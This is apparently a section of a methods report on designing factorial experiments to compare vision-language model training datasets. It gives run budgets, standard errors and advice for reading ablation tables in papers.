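The group should choose its benchmarks, their weights in the average and its main comparison before anyone starts curating. It should also keep some benchmarks from the people who choose the data, so that it can measure gains on tests that did not guide the curation. DatologyAI's gain on such tests was smaller than its gain on the rest, but it is better evidence of a general improvement. The group should decontaminate both datasets in the same way.

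Pilot runs can show which benchmarks are worth including. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between different models by the variation between a model's final checkpoints. A high ratio means the differences between models are large relative to the noise. Benchmarks with higher ratios were more likely to rank small and large models in the same order. Replacing accuracy with a measure based on the probability of the correct answer raised agreement between small and large models from 77.0% to 83.7% of dataset comparisons. For the smallest VLMs, which may get almost every hard question wrong, such a measure could reveal progress that accuracy misses.

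### A study with 24 runs

A small study could train models on a public dataset and on its curated version, with the vision encoder either frozen or trainable. With two model sizes (1B and 4B) and three seeds per configuration, this takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 runs.

Xie and colleagues report that training a 4B model on 10 billion tokens took about 480 GPU-hours. This is plausible, since the figure for DataComp-VLM's 2B model implies about 540 for the same run. If GPU-hours rise in proportion to parameters, a run with a 1B model takes about 110.

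| | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1B models, 10 billion tokens | 12 | 1,300 |
| 4B models, 10 billion tokens | 12 | 5,800 |
| Learning-rate tests, 2.5 billion tokens | 24 short runs | 1,800 |
| Total | | 8,900 |

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the study would cost about $18,000, not counting evaluation and the work of preparing the data.

All 24 runs contribute to the overall data effect and to the overall interaction, while an estimate for one size uses 12. If the average score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points between seeds, the standard errors are:

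| Estimate | Runs compared | SE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Data effect over both methods and sizes | 12 and 12 | 0.6 |
| Data effect at one size | 6 and 6 | 0.8 |
| Interaction of data and method | Four groups of 6 | 1.1 |
| Change in that interaction between sizes | Eight groups of 3 | 2.3 |

A one-at-a-time study would split the same 24 runs into six for the baseline and six for each of the three changes. Its standard error for the data effect would be 0.8 instead of 0.6, and it couldn't measure any interaction. The factorial study can detect an interaction between data and method as small as about 2.3 points. It can also reliably detect a difference in this interaction between the two model sizes if that difference is at least 4.6 points, but detecting a smaller one would require more seeds.

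If money is short, the group should first cut the third seed for the 4B models, which removes four runs and saves about 1,900 GPU-hours. Cutting the third seed for the 1B models saves only about 440, so that should come later. If the budget is still too small, the group can drop the 4B models altogether and run the four combinations at 1B with three seeds for about 1,300 GPU-hours, plus tuning. This would still separate data from method at 1B, but it would provide no evidence about the size gap.

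The group shouldn't save money by running only half of the eight combinations. In an example from Rocke's *Fractional Factorial Designs* (2025), every run at 250 degrees uses 1.0% catalyst and every run at 200 degrees uses 1.5%, so no analysis can separate the effect of temperature from that of catalyst. A balanced half of a three-factor design avoids this problem, but its estimate of the data effect also includes the interaction between method and size. Half-designs are safer with more factors. Sengupta ran 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes, and the estimate for each change was mixed only with an interaction among the other four, which is more likely to be small.

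Dropping every repeat would also be a mistake. Sengupta first estimated the noise from a single seed by assuming that most of the measured effects were zero. Repeated runs showed that the true noise was about a sixth of that estimate, so Sengupta had at first dismissed real effects as chance.

Researchers can sometimes test several small changes to the data in one training run, as *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) did with a language model. This approach could show whether a few thousand added examples teach a narrow skill, but it doesn't suit a comparison of whole mixtures, because changing much of the data could affect every other experiment in the run.

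### Reading a paper without these controls

Most VLM papers lack a factorial design, and many report a single run. An ablation table, where researchers change one part of their own model, often provides more useful evidence than the comparison with rival models. A reader can check the table for two rows that share a backbone, encoder, token budget and training method. If no such pair exists, the paper may still help someone choose a model, but it can't show what made the model better.

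When a suitable pair exists, it helps to check how the researchers treated the baseline. A new dataset has an advantage if they tuned the learning rate on it and reused that rate for the old one, if a stronger teacher model wrote its answers, or if they chose the benchmarks after seeing early results. If the paper doesn't report these details, they remain possible explanations for the gap.

The next check is the size of the difference. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) is unusually open about relying on single runs. When its main models were retrained with two more seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the score, and the paper advises treating differences below about one point as ties. For papers that provide no such figure, DatologyAI's results suggest a threshold of 1 to 4 points for an average over about 20 benchmarks. A quick way to see whether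 the lead depends on a single skill is to recalculate the average without the benchmark that changed most.

Some papers report the baseline, the new data alone and the new method alone, but not the two together. Adding the separate gains to the baseline predicts the missing score only if data and method don't interact. Other papers report only the baseline and the model with both changes, so they give no basis for dividing the gain between data and method.
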